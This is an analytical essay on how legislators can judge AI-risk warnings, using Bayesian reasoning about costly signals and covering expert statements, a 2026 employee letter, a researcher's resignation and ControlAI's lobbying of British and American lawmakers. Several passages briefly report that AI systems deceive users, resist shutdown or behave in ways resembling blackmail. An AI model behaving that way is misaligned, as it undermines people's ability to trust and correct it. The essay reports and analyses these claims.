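In real testimony, people can rarely lie without consequences. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik places lying without consequences at one end of a continuum and facts that people can withhold but not falsify at the other. Lying to Congress is a crime, and scientists have reputations to lose. But these penalties work badly on forecasts, because it is very hard to show that someone who gave a 50% probability was lying.

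### What a resignation adds

A costly signal is an act that persuades because someone who did not believe what they were saying would lose a lot by doing it. But if people who believed in the danger and people who didn't were equally likely to perform the act, a legislator could not use it to tell who believed the warning, however large the loss.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a danger is real after new evidence arrives. Let *p* be the probability before the evidence, *a* the chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, and *b* the chance of seeing it if not. The new probability is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

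In a made-up example, a senator thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's next system is seriously dangerous. The company's chief executive has a 60% chance of warning about it if the danger is real and a 40% chance if it isn't, since warnings also attract attention and investors. In 10,000 such cases, the danger is real in 500. The chief executive gives a warning in 300 of those, and in 3,800 of the other 9,500. The danger is therefore real in 300 of the 4,100 cases with a warning, or about 7%, so a warning should barely change the senator's estimate.

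Suppose an employee resigns and gives up valuable shares. Most people don't do this even when they are frightened, so the probability is 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.01 if not. That makes 50 resignations in the dangerous cases and 95 in the others, so the danger is real in 50 out of 145 resignations, or about 34%. The employee is much less likely than the chief executive to act, but is ten times as likely to act when the danger is real as when it isn't, compared with only 1.5 times for the chief executive.

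Two corrections can greatly reduce these numbers. The first applies to lists of names. If ten chief executives warn, and each has separate evidence, the senator should apply the ratio of 1.5 ten times, which raises her estimate to about 75%. But if the same essay convinced all ten, their signatures provide little more evidence than one.

The second applies to large workforces. The 34% figure holds only if the senator had picked out this employee before knowing what they would do. Usually she hears about whoever happened to quit, and in a large enough company somebody will quit over almost anything.

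| What the senator learns | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if not | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive warns | 60% | 40% | 7% |
| Ten warn, each on separate evidence | 0.6% | 0.01% | 75% |
| Ten warn, all on one shared argument | 60% | 40% | 7% |
| One employee, picked in advance, resigns | 10% | 1% | 34% |
| At least one of 20 employees resigns | 88% | 18% | 20% |
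| At least one of 1,000 employees resigns | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 5% |

In the company of 1,000, about ten people would resign if the danger were small and about 100 if it were real. The senator should therefore ask how many have left, a number that viral posts seldom include.

A sacrifice shows sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. The tenfold ratio holds only if something the employee saw at work makes resignation more likely when the danger is real. Someone who arrived already convinced might have resigned either way, so a sceptic who joined and became frightened would be better evidence. This matters particularly for Anthropic, which was founded by OpenAI employees who were worried about safety, according to Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Its staff have presumably included many worried people from the beginning.

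### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and climate. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

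Signing committed most of these people to very little, since they did not have to give a probability, describe how extinction would happen or support any policy. Two months earlier, executives from the major AI companies had not signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). They did sign the extinction statement, which contained no request that would slow their own companies down.

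The statement was more believable because its signatories were varied. A desire to sell chatbots could explain Sam Altman's signature, but not Bengio's. A climate scientist who signed, however, was probably relying on what AI scientists had said, and so added little evidence. Hinton had given up his job at Google that spring to speak freely. At 75 he had less of a career to risk than a younger researcher, but he was also admitting that systems of a kind he had helped to invent could be dangerous, which is hard to do.

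The campaign group ControlAI has built its private briefings around this list. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that if a campaigner begins by saying that AI could cause extinction, the legislator asks how, and the campaigner then has to prove it without the standing to do so. García Martínez therefore shows the signatories first and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. By the time ControlAI makes its own case, the legislator is already wondering why the people building AI would sign such a statement.

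A public statement signed by well-known experts is a sensible answer to the cheap-talk problem, since it lets a group with a known agenda have other people vouch for the danger. But a legislator reading the list is likely to mistake the signatures for independent judgements, and the list doesn't show which experts declined to sign.

### Marketing, or a bid for favourable rules

Legislators sometimes tell ControlAI that technology bosses are exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and points to Hinton's departure from Google and to employees who gave up equity to speak out. In the terms used above, ControlAI responds to a suspicion of cheap talk by citing costly signals.

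Before the extinction statement, in March 2023, the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant argued that apocalyptic talk about AI's power served Altman's marketing strategy. When Anthropic researchers issued new warnings in September 2026, the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that she was shocked by them but that some of it might be publicity before the companies' share listings, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Anthropic-chefen*. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay by Jones (2026) for the British campaign Pull the Plug, used the term "criti-hype" for companies promoting their technology by criticising it in extravagant terms.

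If the critics are right, a chief executive would warn of a danger almost as often when there was none as when there was one. If the two probabilities were equal, the senator who thought the danger 5% likely should ignore the warning and keep her estimate at 5%. She would have no new evidence that AI is safe, so critics can't conclude that a warning is false just because executives profit from giving it.

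Some evidence does suggest that warnings are cheap for AI companies. Anthropic reportedly told prospective investors that future models might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Reportedly Warns Models Might Exhibit Behaviours Resembling Blackmail* (2026). Investors bought the shares anyway, as Channel 4 News observed in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026). Had they fled, the company's warnings would have been expensive and so more believable. (A prospectus is an odd place to look for sincerity in any case, because companies list every risk they can think of there to protect themselves from lawsuits.)

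If the alarm is marketing, people in the industry should sound calmer in private than in public. But Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September warnings, wrote that executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press and then expressed fear privately. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, the Axios journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) said they had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Coxon's account is one man's, and talking to a reporter is not quite private, but both reports count against the idea that the fear is an act.

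A related suspicion is that companies warn about AI to get rules that suit them. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated in 2023 that the Center for AI Safety's campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation, and complained that its funding was opaque. The Los Angeles Times compared this to Facebook asking for regulation and then gaining a say in it. Shaping regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain is usually called regulatory capture. For example, rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect them from smaller rivals.

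OpenAI and other companies have given people reason to be suspicious. They publicly welcome oversight but have at times warned in private against steps they find too burdensome, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. On the day legislators were reacting to Coxon, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the "AI policy window" was open and that the company intended to use it. But this is mainly a reason to distrust a company's draft bill. A senator can accept that a danger is real and still refuse to let the company that described it write the law. This suspicion is also harder to apply to professors and to employees who have just left.

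### Experts who disagree

A list of signatories includes only people who agree with the statement, and some prominent AI scientists don't. Field (2025) noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yann LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that might escape control.

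Field thinks many sceptics are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. One argument concerns instrumental convergence, the tendency of a capable system to pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever its main goal is. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) People who knew the safety concepts worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

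Field's data only weakly support the view that experts disagree partly because some of them haven't studied the question. If Field is right, a legislator should give more weight to those who have, and most of them are worried. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave respondents short passages, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and found no clear change in their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result hardly supports the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the case.

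The sample also has problems. Nine in ten people didn't reply, those interested in safety were probably more likely to reply, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. The answers also predate the advances of 2026, which matters for questions such as whether highly capable AI is too far away to worry about (42% said it was).

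People also disagree about whether working at an AI company makes someone more of an expert. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that it makes them less reliable, and that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to dismiss people who can see models that the public can't. How much inside access helps depends on the claim. Staff are well placed to know how fast the next model is improving or how often it notices that it's being tested, but access to today's models helps less with predicting whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

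### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which soon had 1,171 signatories and reached nearly 1,400 by September, according to Scripps News. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress.

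This partly addresses the second correction, because over a thousand employees signed, far more than the one disgruntled employee any large company might have. Some were also unusually senior, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

The letter was only weak evidence of its signers' conviction, though, because signing carried little risk at some companies. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Anthropic's own chief executive had signed, so its employees took no great risk by signing too. Signing may have taken more nerve at Meta, which declined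 to comment.

The open letter attracted many signatures partly because it asked for little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording for this reason. The letter asked only for preparation, so people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. The drafters wrote "pace" instead of "pause" and did not spell out the threat of extinction. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google signatory, Danny Sawyer, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools for pacing should take.

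A legislator could reasonably conclude that many insiders expected automated research soon and wanted the option of slowing it, but not that the 1,171 signatories wanted a slowdown now. The narrow wording that attracted the signatures was lost in news coverage. CNN said in its headline that the signatories were calling for a slowdown, and Scripps News later told readers that they had urged the government to rein in Big Tech.

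The signatories' views are not fully independent either, because they work for a handful of companies, read each other's research and often know each other. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, also helped to organise the letter. The number of signatures is still useful evidence of what staff believe, but much weaker evidence of how many separate reasons they have for believing it.

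### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (TheWrap, 2026) quoted him as saying that many OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

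Some coverage exaggerated Coxon's warning. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not say that the companies' safety work was fake. He said that it was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the race would push it to cut corners later. He was therefore not exposing hidden wrongdoing, as a whistleblower usually does, but judging where things were heading, and outsiders can't check that kind of claim.

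Coxon had visibly given up money to give his warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, as the company headed for a stock-market listing. Most researchers who had resigned over safety at other companies had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That's true, but he still held equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial stake in the industry.

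Two more senior colleagues backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies carried on because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would overtake them.

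Hubinger's statement seems to me stronger evidence than his 10% estimate, because finding a plan is his job and people don't often volunteer that their own work is failing. The estimate is a personal one, with no calculation that others could inspect, and he did not explain how AI would kill everyone. He also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about systems that improve themselves. However, Anthropic did not disown him. When asked for comment, it referred CNN to his follow-up post, so speaking candidly probably put his career at less risk than it would have at most companies.

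A careful senator would give the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Marks much less weight than three independent warnings, because Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, all three had worked at the same company, and they relied on much the same argument about self-improving AI. Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, widened the range of sources slightly when they gave similar warnings to NBC that week, as The Indian Express reported. Both had joined METR, where they were more independent than they would be at an AI company, though their jobs still depended on the danger being worth measuring.

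Anthropic had described early signs that its AI progress might be accelerating in its August risk report, according to Dagens PS, so Jones went too far in objecting that there was no evidence behind the warnings, including for self-improvement. But VandeHei and Allen, who wanted members of Congress to pay attention, conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

### How Congress reacted

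Politicians in both parties reacted quickly. By the next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had called for a new federal regulator. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "scary stuff" on television. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when he invited senators to his private briefing, and within eight days the British parliament had asked Coxon to give evidence, according to Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*.

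It's hard to say how much of this was Coxon's doing. Several AI security incidents that summer had already alarmed legislators, and Josh Hawley's investigation of one of them led to the hearing of 30 September. Pachocki had warned two days before Coxon that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor it. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were writing a bill on catastrophic risks by July. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence anyway. Luna and Cruz are more interesting cases, because Republican leaders were resisting regulation and neither had an obvious partisan reason to join in.

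Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, suggested to the Wall Street Journal that Coxon's post had an impact because most politicians had never heard from an actual researcher before. Few had been in the room when Bengio and Russell testified in 2023, so he may be partly right. Coxon also wrote in plain language, made a sacrifice that anyone could understand and had a senior colleague confirm his account within hours. The July letter had far more signatories and far more eminent ones, but nobody had to give anything up to sign it. This contrast fits the theory of costly signals. But it's only one case, it followed a summer of incidents, and a post with more than 100 million views would have got politicians' attention whatever the quality of its evidence.

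Many were unmoved by the warning. President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction and worried about losing to China, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against emergency legislation. The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* that none of the bills in the House appeared close to becoming law before members left to campaign for the midterm elections. Even those who took the warning seriously often addressed narrower risks. Klobuchar and Cruz said their proposal dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI might make easier to carry out, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were afraid of AI itself.

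Other politicians questioned the motives behind the warning. Cruz found the subject scary, but he and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, both shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the push for regulation "naked political activism".

These doubts gained some support on 24 September, when the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. The firm had also advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon had told Fox News that he had "not at all" worked with third parties on going public. He made a narrower claim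 to the Washington Post, that no organisation had helped to promote his announcement before he posted it, though he acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to spread it, according to the conservative site RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). An email sent the day after his post is hard to reconcile with what he told Fox News, but compatible with what he told the Washington Post. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

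Pirate Wires did not dispute what Coxon had said about AI, and he gave up the same shares regardless of who booked his interviews. But a firm that promotes resignations can choose the most persuasive of several people who quit, which makes the second correction worse. The denial did more direct damage. Legislators cannot check whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, so they may reasonably judge a man's word on that by checking what he said about having a publicist. A safety group that helps someone go public would do better to disclose its help on the first day.

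## Private briefings: from first contact to public support

In a private briefing, unlike when reading a post such as Jacob Coxon's, legislators can interrupt, object and ask basic questions without revealing their ignorance to anyone outside the room. ControlAI, a campaign group that started in London, has built its British work on these meetings. By 5 May 2026 it had collected signatures from 125 politicians on a statement about the danger of superintelligence, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza of the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Nearly all the evidence about the campaign comes from ControlAI or people close to it, but they have published enough figures for outsiders to check some against others.

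### One British briefing, step by step

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave between September 2024 and February 2026. She leads a team of about three policy advisers, who had no contacts in Parliament when they started.

At first García Martínez looked for politicians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so ControlAI began writing to politicians it had never met, and more of them agreed to a meeting than she had expected. When a politician didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thought busy people reply to whatever is at the top of their inbox when they have a moment. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her.

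Before a meeting, she looks up what the politician has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates. The briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. She shows the list of experts who signed the 2023 extinction statement, then explains why they are worried. She uses phrases a politician could repeat to constituents, such as "grown, not built" to describe AI. She also brings press articles, which politicians often ask to keep. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same each time and uses the rest to try new arguments. Staffers are the best people to try them on because they are more open about what they haven't understood.

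Researchers who visit Parliament can have much less time. *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* (Wymes, 2026) describes how an Oxford AI governance team prepared for months to give briefings of under five minutes. García Martínez learned not to hurry even when a meeting started late. An MP offered to buy coffee, and she declined because of the queue, but her colleague accepted. She regretted the lost minutes while the MP stood in line. Her colleague told her afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points seem to be selling something.

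In another meeting, a politician stopped her halfway through to ask what one person could do about any of this. She now mentions the next step earlier. Usually it is to sign ControlAI's statement, which has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
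- The UK should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

At the end, she asks which colleagues might be interested, and asks for an introduction if she can't reach them herself. ControlAI hopes that people who sign will later speak publicly about the danger and then act on it in Parliament.

### What politicians knew and what they asked

In her first 70 or so briefings, García Martínez found that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Typically, they had used a chatbot occasionally, for example to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. This shortage of staff probably explains why politicians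 attended 126 of the 140 introductory briefings themselves.

Many were surprised to learn that AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down without any engineer programming them to. Some assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. One said that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous: "That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. Others were fatalistic and asked how governments would manage superintelligence if they couldn't even get videos of suicides taken off the internet. Politicians also raised China, García Martínez said when a reader asked why her first account left it out.

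In her meetings, a politician's background mattered more than their party, though she had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel different. It made a difference if the politician had studied computing, worked on a related law or had a child in the technology industry.

Several politicians said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. This reflects well on ControlAI, but it also means that many of them had heard only from people with strong views. Using a chatbot to draft a speech does little to prepare a politician to judge whether ControlAI's account of superintelligence is right, and a 45-minute meeting with two campaigners doesn't help much.

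### Growth after the first fifty

García Martínez says the first signature was the hardest to get, because nobody else had signed the statement and signing seemed risky. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the number grew steadily as she gave more briefings. After that, each new supporter took less work. Supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted.

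The dated figures partly support her. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed just over 70 politicians, and about a third had signed. That is roughly 24 signatures, or about four a month since ControlAI began briefing systematically in November 2024. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter, Lord Goldsmith, on 11 November, so it had gained about 11 a month since mid-May. Over the same period, her introductory briefings to politicians fell from about 12 a month to about six. Unless her colleagues made up the difference by giving briefings without her, ControlAI was getting nearly three times as many signatures from half as many briefings.

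But growth then slowed, and the campaign took almost six more months to get from 90 supporters to 125, about six a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125" at the end of July 2026. In February, García Martínez had written that the message was spreading faster and faster, which may have been true of speeches and newspaper articles but wasn't true of signatures. Perhaps most of the politicians who were easy to persuade had signed by then. ControlAI was also turning to parliamentary debates and amendments, which would have left less time for recruiting.

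### What the success rate leaves out

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that a third of the politicians she had met had signed. By March 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), put the figure for British lawmakers at about half, and lgonza's assessment gives 48.5%.

For the overall rate to rise that far, the later briefings must have gone much better than the early ones, or some politicians must have signed months after their meeting. García Martínez had briefed 126 politicians by February 2026, and 48.5% of them, about 61, had signed. If 24 of those signatures came from the first 70 people, 37 came from the next 56, a success rate of about two in three. Practice could explain some of this improvement, but by then supporters were making introductions, presumably to colleagues they thought would be sympathetic.

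The 48.5% rate covers only politicians who did not yet support the campaign when their meeting began. It excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, for example by email, or in person before the meeting started. This is the right way to measure what a briefing achieves. Because everyone excluded had signed, the exclusions lower the rate and so can't explain its rise from one in three.

The rate and the total don't match because some politicians must have signed without being persuaded in a briefing. The assessment reports more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78 signatures, 47 short of the total of 125. If only the 126 meetings with politicians count, the shortfall is 64, about half of all the signatures. MPs and peers can add their names to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* by sending a quick email. The assessment attributes only five to ten supporters to constituents' emails,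 so colleagues probably brought in many of the rest. Briefings may have contributed indirectly to these signatures, since the colleagues had often attended one.

Neither rate covers the politicians who never agreed to a meeting. ControlAI says it wrote to every British lawmaker, and by lgonza's count about 8.9% of them are supporters. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who don't, so ControlAI shouldn't expect to persuade half of the others if it meets them.

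### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months with the results of eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and among the most efficient in its use of staff, signing up about 94 politicians a year, or 31 for each full-time adviser.

| Campaign and starting year | Support gained | Time | Staff on parliamentary work | What supporters did | Authors' rating of the commitment |
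|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed the statement on superintelligence | High |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 192 MPs, 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill | High |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | About 1 year | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on leaving the EU | Moderate |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles | Low |
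| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Signed letters against net-zero policies | Medium |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge (2025) | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge | High |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters | About 1 year | Unknown | Promised to vote with the climate in mind | Very low |
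| Results UK (1986) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined cross-party groups on development | Low |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a motion for a climate law | Moderate to high |

The authors are not neutral. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied some of the data. They end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. But they disclose all this, ask readers for criticism, and publish enough detail for readers to redo the calculations.

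ControlAI's lead is smaller than it looks. Of its 125 supporters, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which the figures for Zero Hour and the People's Pledge don't include. The other 93 are split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 are MPs. That is around 35 MPs a year, about the same rate as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge recruited 87 in one year. ControlAI's rate for all 125 supporters is 94 a year counting from December 2024, but 75 counting from September of that year, when García Martínez says she began asking politicians to sign.

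The staff figures don't show a clear advantage for ControlAI over Zero Hour either, although the paper claims they do. Zero Hour gained about 45 parliamentarians a year with one or two people working on Parliament, or 22 to 45 per person. ControlAI's figure of 31 is in the middle of that range. Zero Hour's average also covers more than five years, and a campaign may well recruit its most willing supporters in the first two.

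The commitments differ too much for a single ranking to mean much. Greenpeace was collecting promises from voters. The authors rate the Big Ask's request as moderate to high, yet describe signing that kind of motion as essentially adding a name to a list. They also gave ControlAI's own request its "high" rating.

Their best argument is that ControlAI started with no founders from inside politics, no famous early supporters and no public movement behind it. Zero Hour, by contrast, began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and Boris Johnson signed its People's Pledge within ten days of the launch. Getting 46 MPs to sign a statement that mentions human extinction, on a subject most of them barely knew, is impressive even if Zero Hour was just as fast. But the newness of the subject can also help, because an MP can sign without defying anyone when parties have no settled position.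 On the epistemic-community account, outsiders should be most persuasive at this stage.

The paper also counts meetings with ministers, who have far more say over legislation than most of the politicians ControlAI briefed. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI says it has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

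### Washington: staffers first

Outside groups that visit Congress mostly meet staffers. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety. Before the meetings, Orpheus asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent person asked Orpheus not to go.

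Orpheus sent technology staffers a short mass email and got enough meetings to fill the calendar. Many staffers found extinction from AI plausible, though Orpheus had expected them to treat it as science fiction. They were glad somebody was working on it but did not plan to do so themselves. They asked about deepfakes, and about how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many also asked to see a draft bill. Orpheus did not have one, but had helped write a paper of more than 20 pages for a government consultation. Afterwards, Orpheus recommended bringing draft legislation, a one-page summary and business cards. Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* offers similar materials, with four pages to leave with the office and a one-page cheat sheet for the speaker.

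About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted around four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, and thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. This fits Hall and Deardorff's expectation that lobbyists would concentrate on their strongest allies.

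The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2023, made private briefings for congressional staff its main work. It had met more than 50 staffers by the time it was drafting a model AI bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. It counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years, with an average of about six staff, before it closed. It tried to meet most staffers responsible for AI for half an hour every quarter. It said three senior members' offices accepted its edits to their bills, but it did not name the offices, and Congress did not pass the bills.

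Repeated meetings are better evidence of trust than introductions, and by this measure the Center did better than ControlAI in Britain, where only about ten of García Martínez's first 150 or so meetings were follow-ups. But the Center admitted that offices will grant almost any group a meeting or two with a junior employee to avoid causing offence. It put more weight on the legislative directors and committee lawyers who contacted it for advice.

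ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025. In about nine months, slightly more than one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices, according to lgonza. In Canada, a single employee met about 100 lawmakers in the same length of time. Miotti credits this work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings, where Miotti and other campaigners testified. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works.

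These totals are hard to compare. On its American page, ControlAI gives "over 100" as both the number of members and staff it has briefed and the number of briefings. It has not published how many of the people it met in America supported anything afterwards, so there is no American equivalent of the 48.5%.

### Ask for a ban, or start with less?

Campaigners disagree about how much to ask for in these meetings. The Center for AI Policy asked for compulsory security audits of the most advanced models. When it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers tended to respond with "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. Talking about audits got it invited back to meet more senior people. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought Congress would consider a unilateral halt only after protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

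ControlAI believes in saying openly what it wants. García Martínez argues that a group that adjusts its message to each listener will lose everyone's trust when those listeners compare notes. When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". At times she believed them, but 125 politicians have now signed it. She demands much more evidence before giving up a core message than before changing a detail. This worked for her, but campaigns that stuck to an unpopular message and failed are less likely to publish their lessons.

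Orpheus came to a similar view from the other side. In 2023 Orpheus mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list of dangers, and later regretted not stressing it more. Orpheus complained that the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged directness and slowed new work, but accepted that some of them would lose influence if they were completely direct.

Much of this argument treats being frank about the danger and asking for an ambitious remedy as the same thing. In its British statement, ControlAI is frank about the danger but asks only for regulation that the government had already promised, and doesn't mention a ban. According to García Martínez, ControlAI began arguing for a ban as politicians came to understand the issue better. It was not hiding its aim, since in 2025 she was already describing a proposed regulator with the power to forbid superintelligence.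 Still, its most successful request was modest, and the signatures can't show how many politicians would have agreed to a ban at a first meeting.

In the United States, ControlAI openly asks for a global prohibition and refuses to support measures that it thinks miss the point, such as a moratorium on data centres. PauseAI's volunteers have also asked congressional staff for an ambitious treaty between the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI development. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes those meetings as hard to evaluate but broadly encouraging, and staffers asked useful questions. But as Orpheus pointed out, staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't tell them if they wasted everyone's time.

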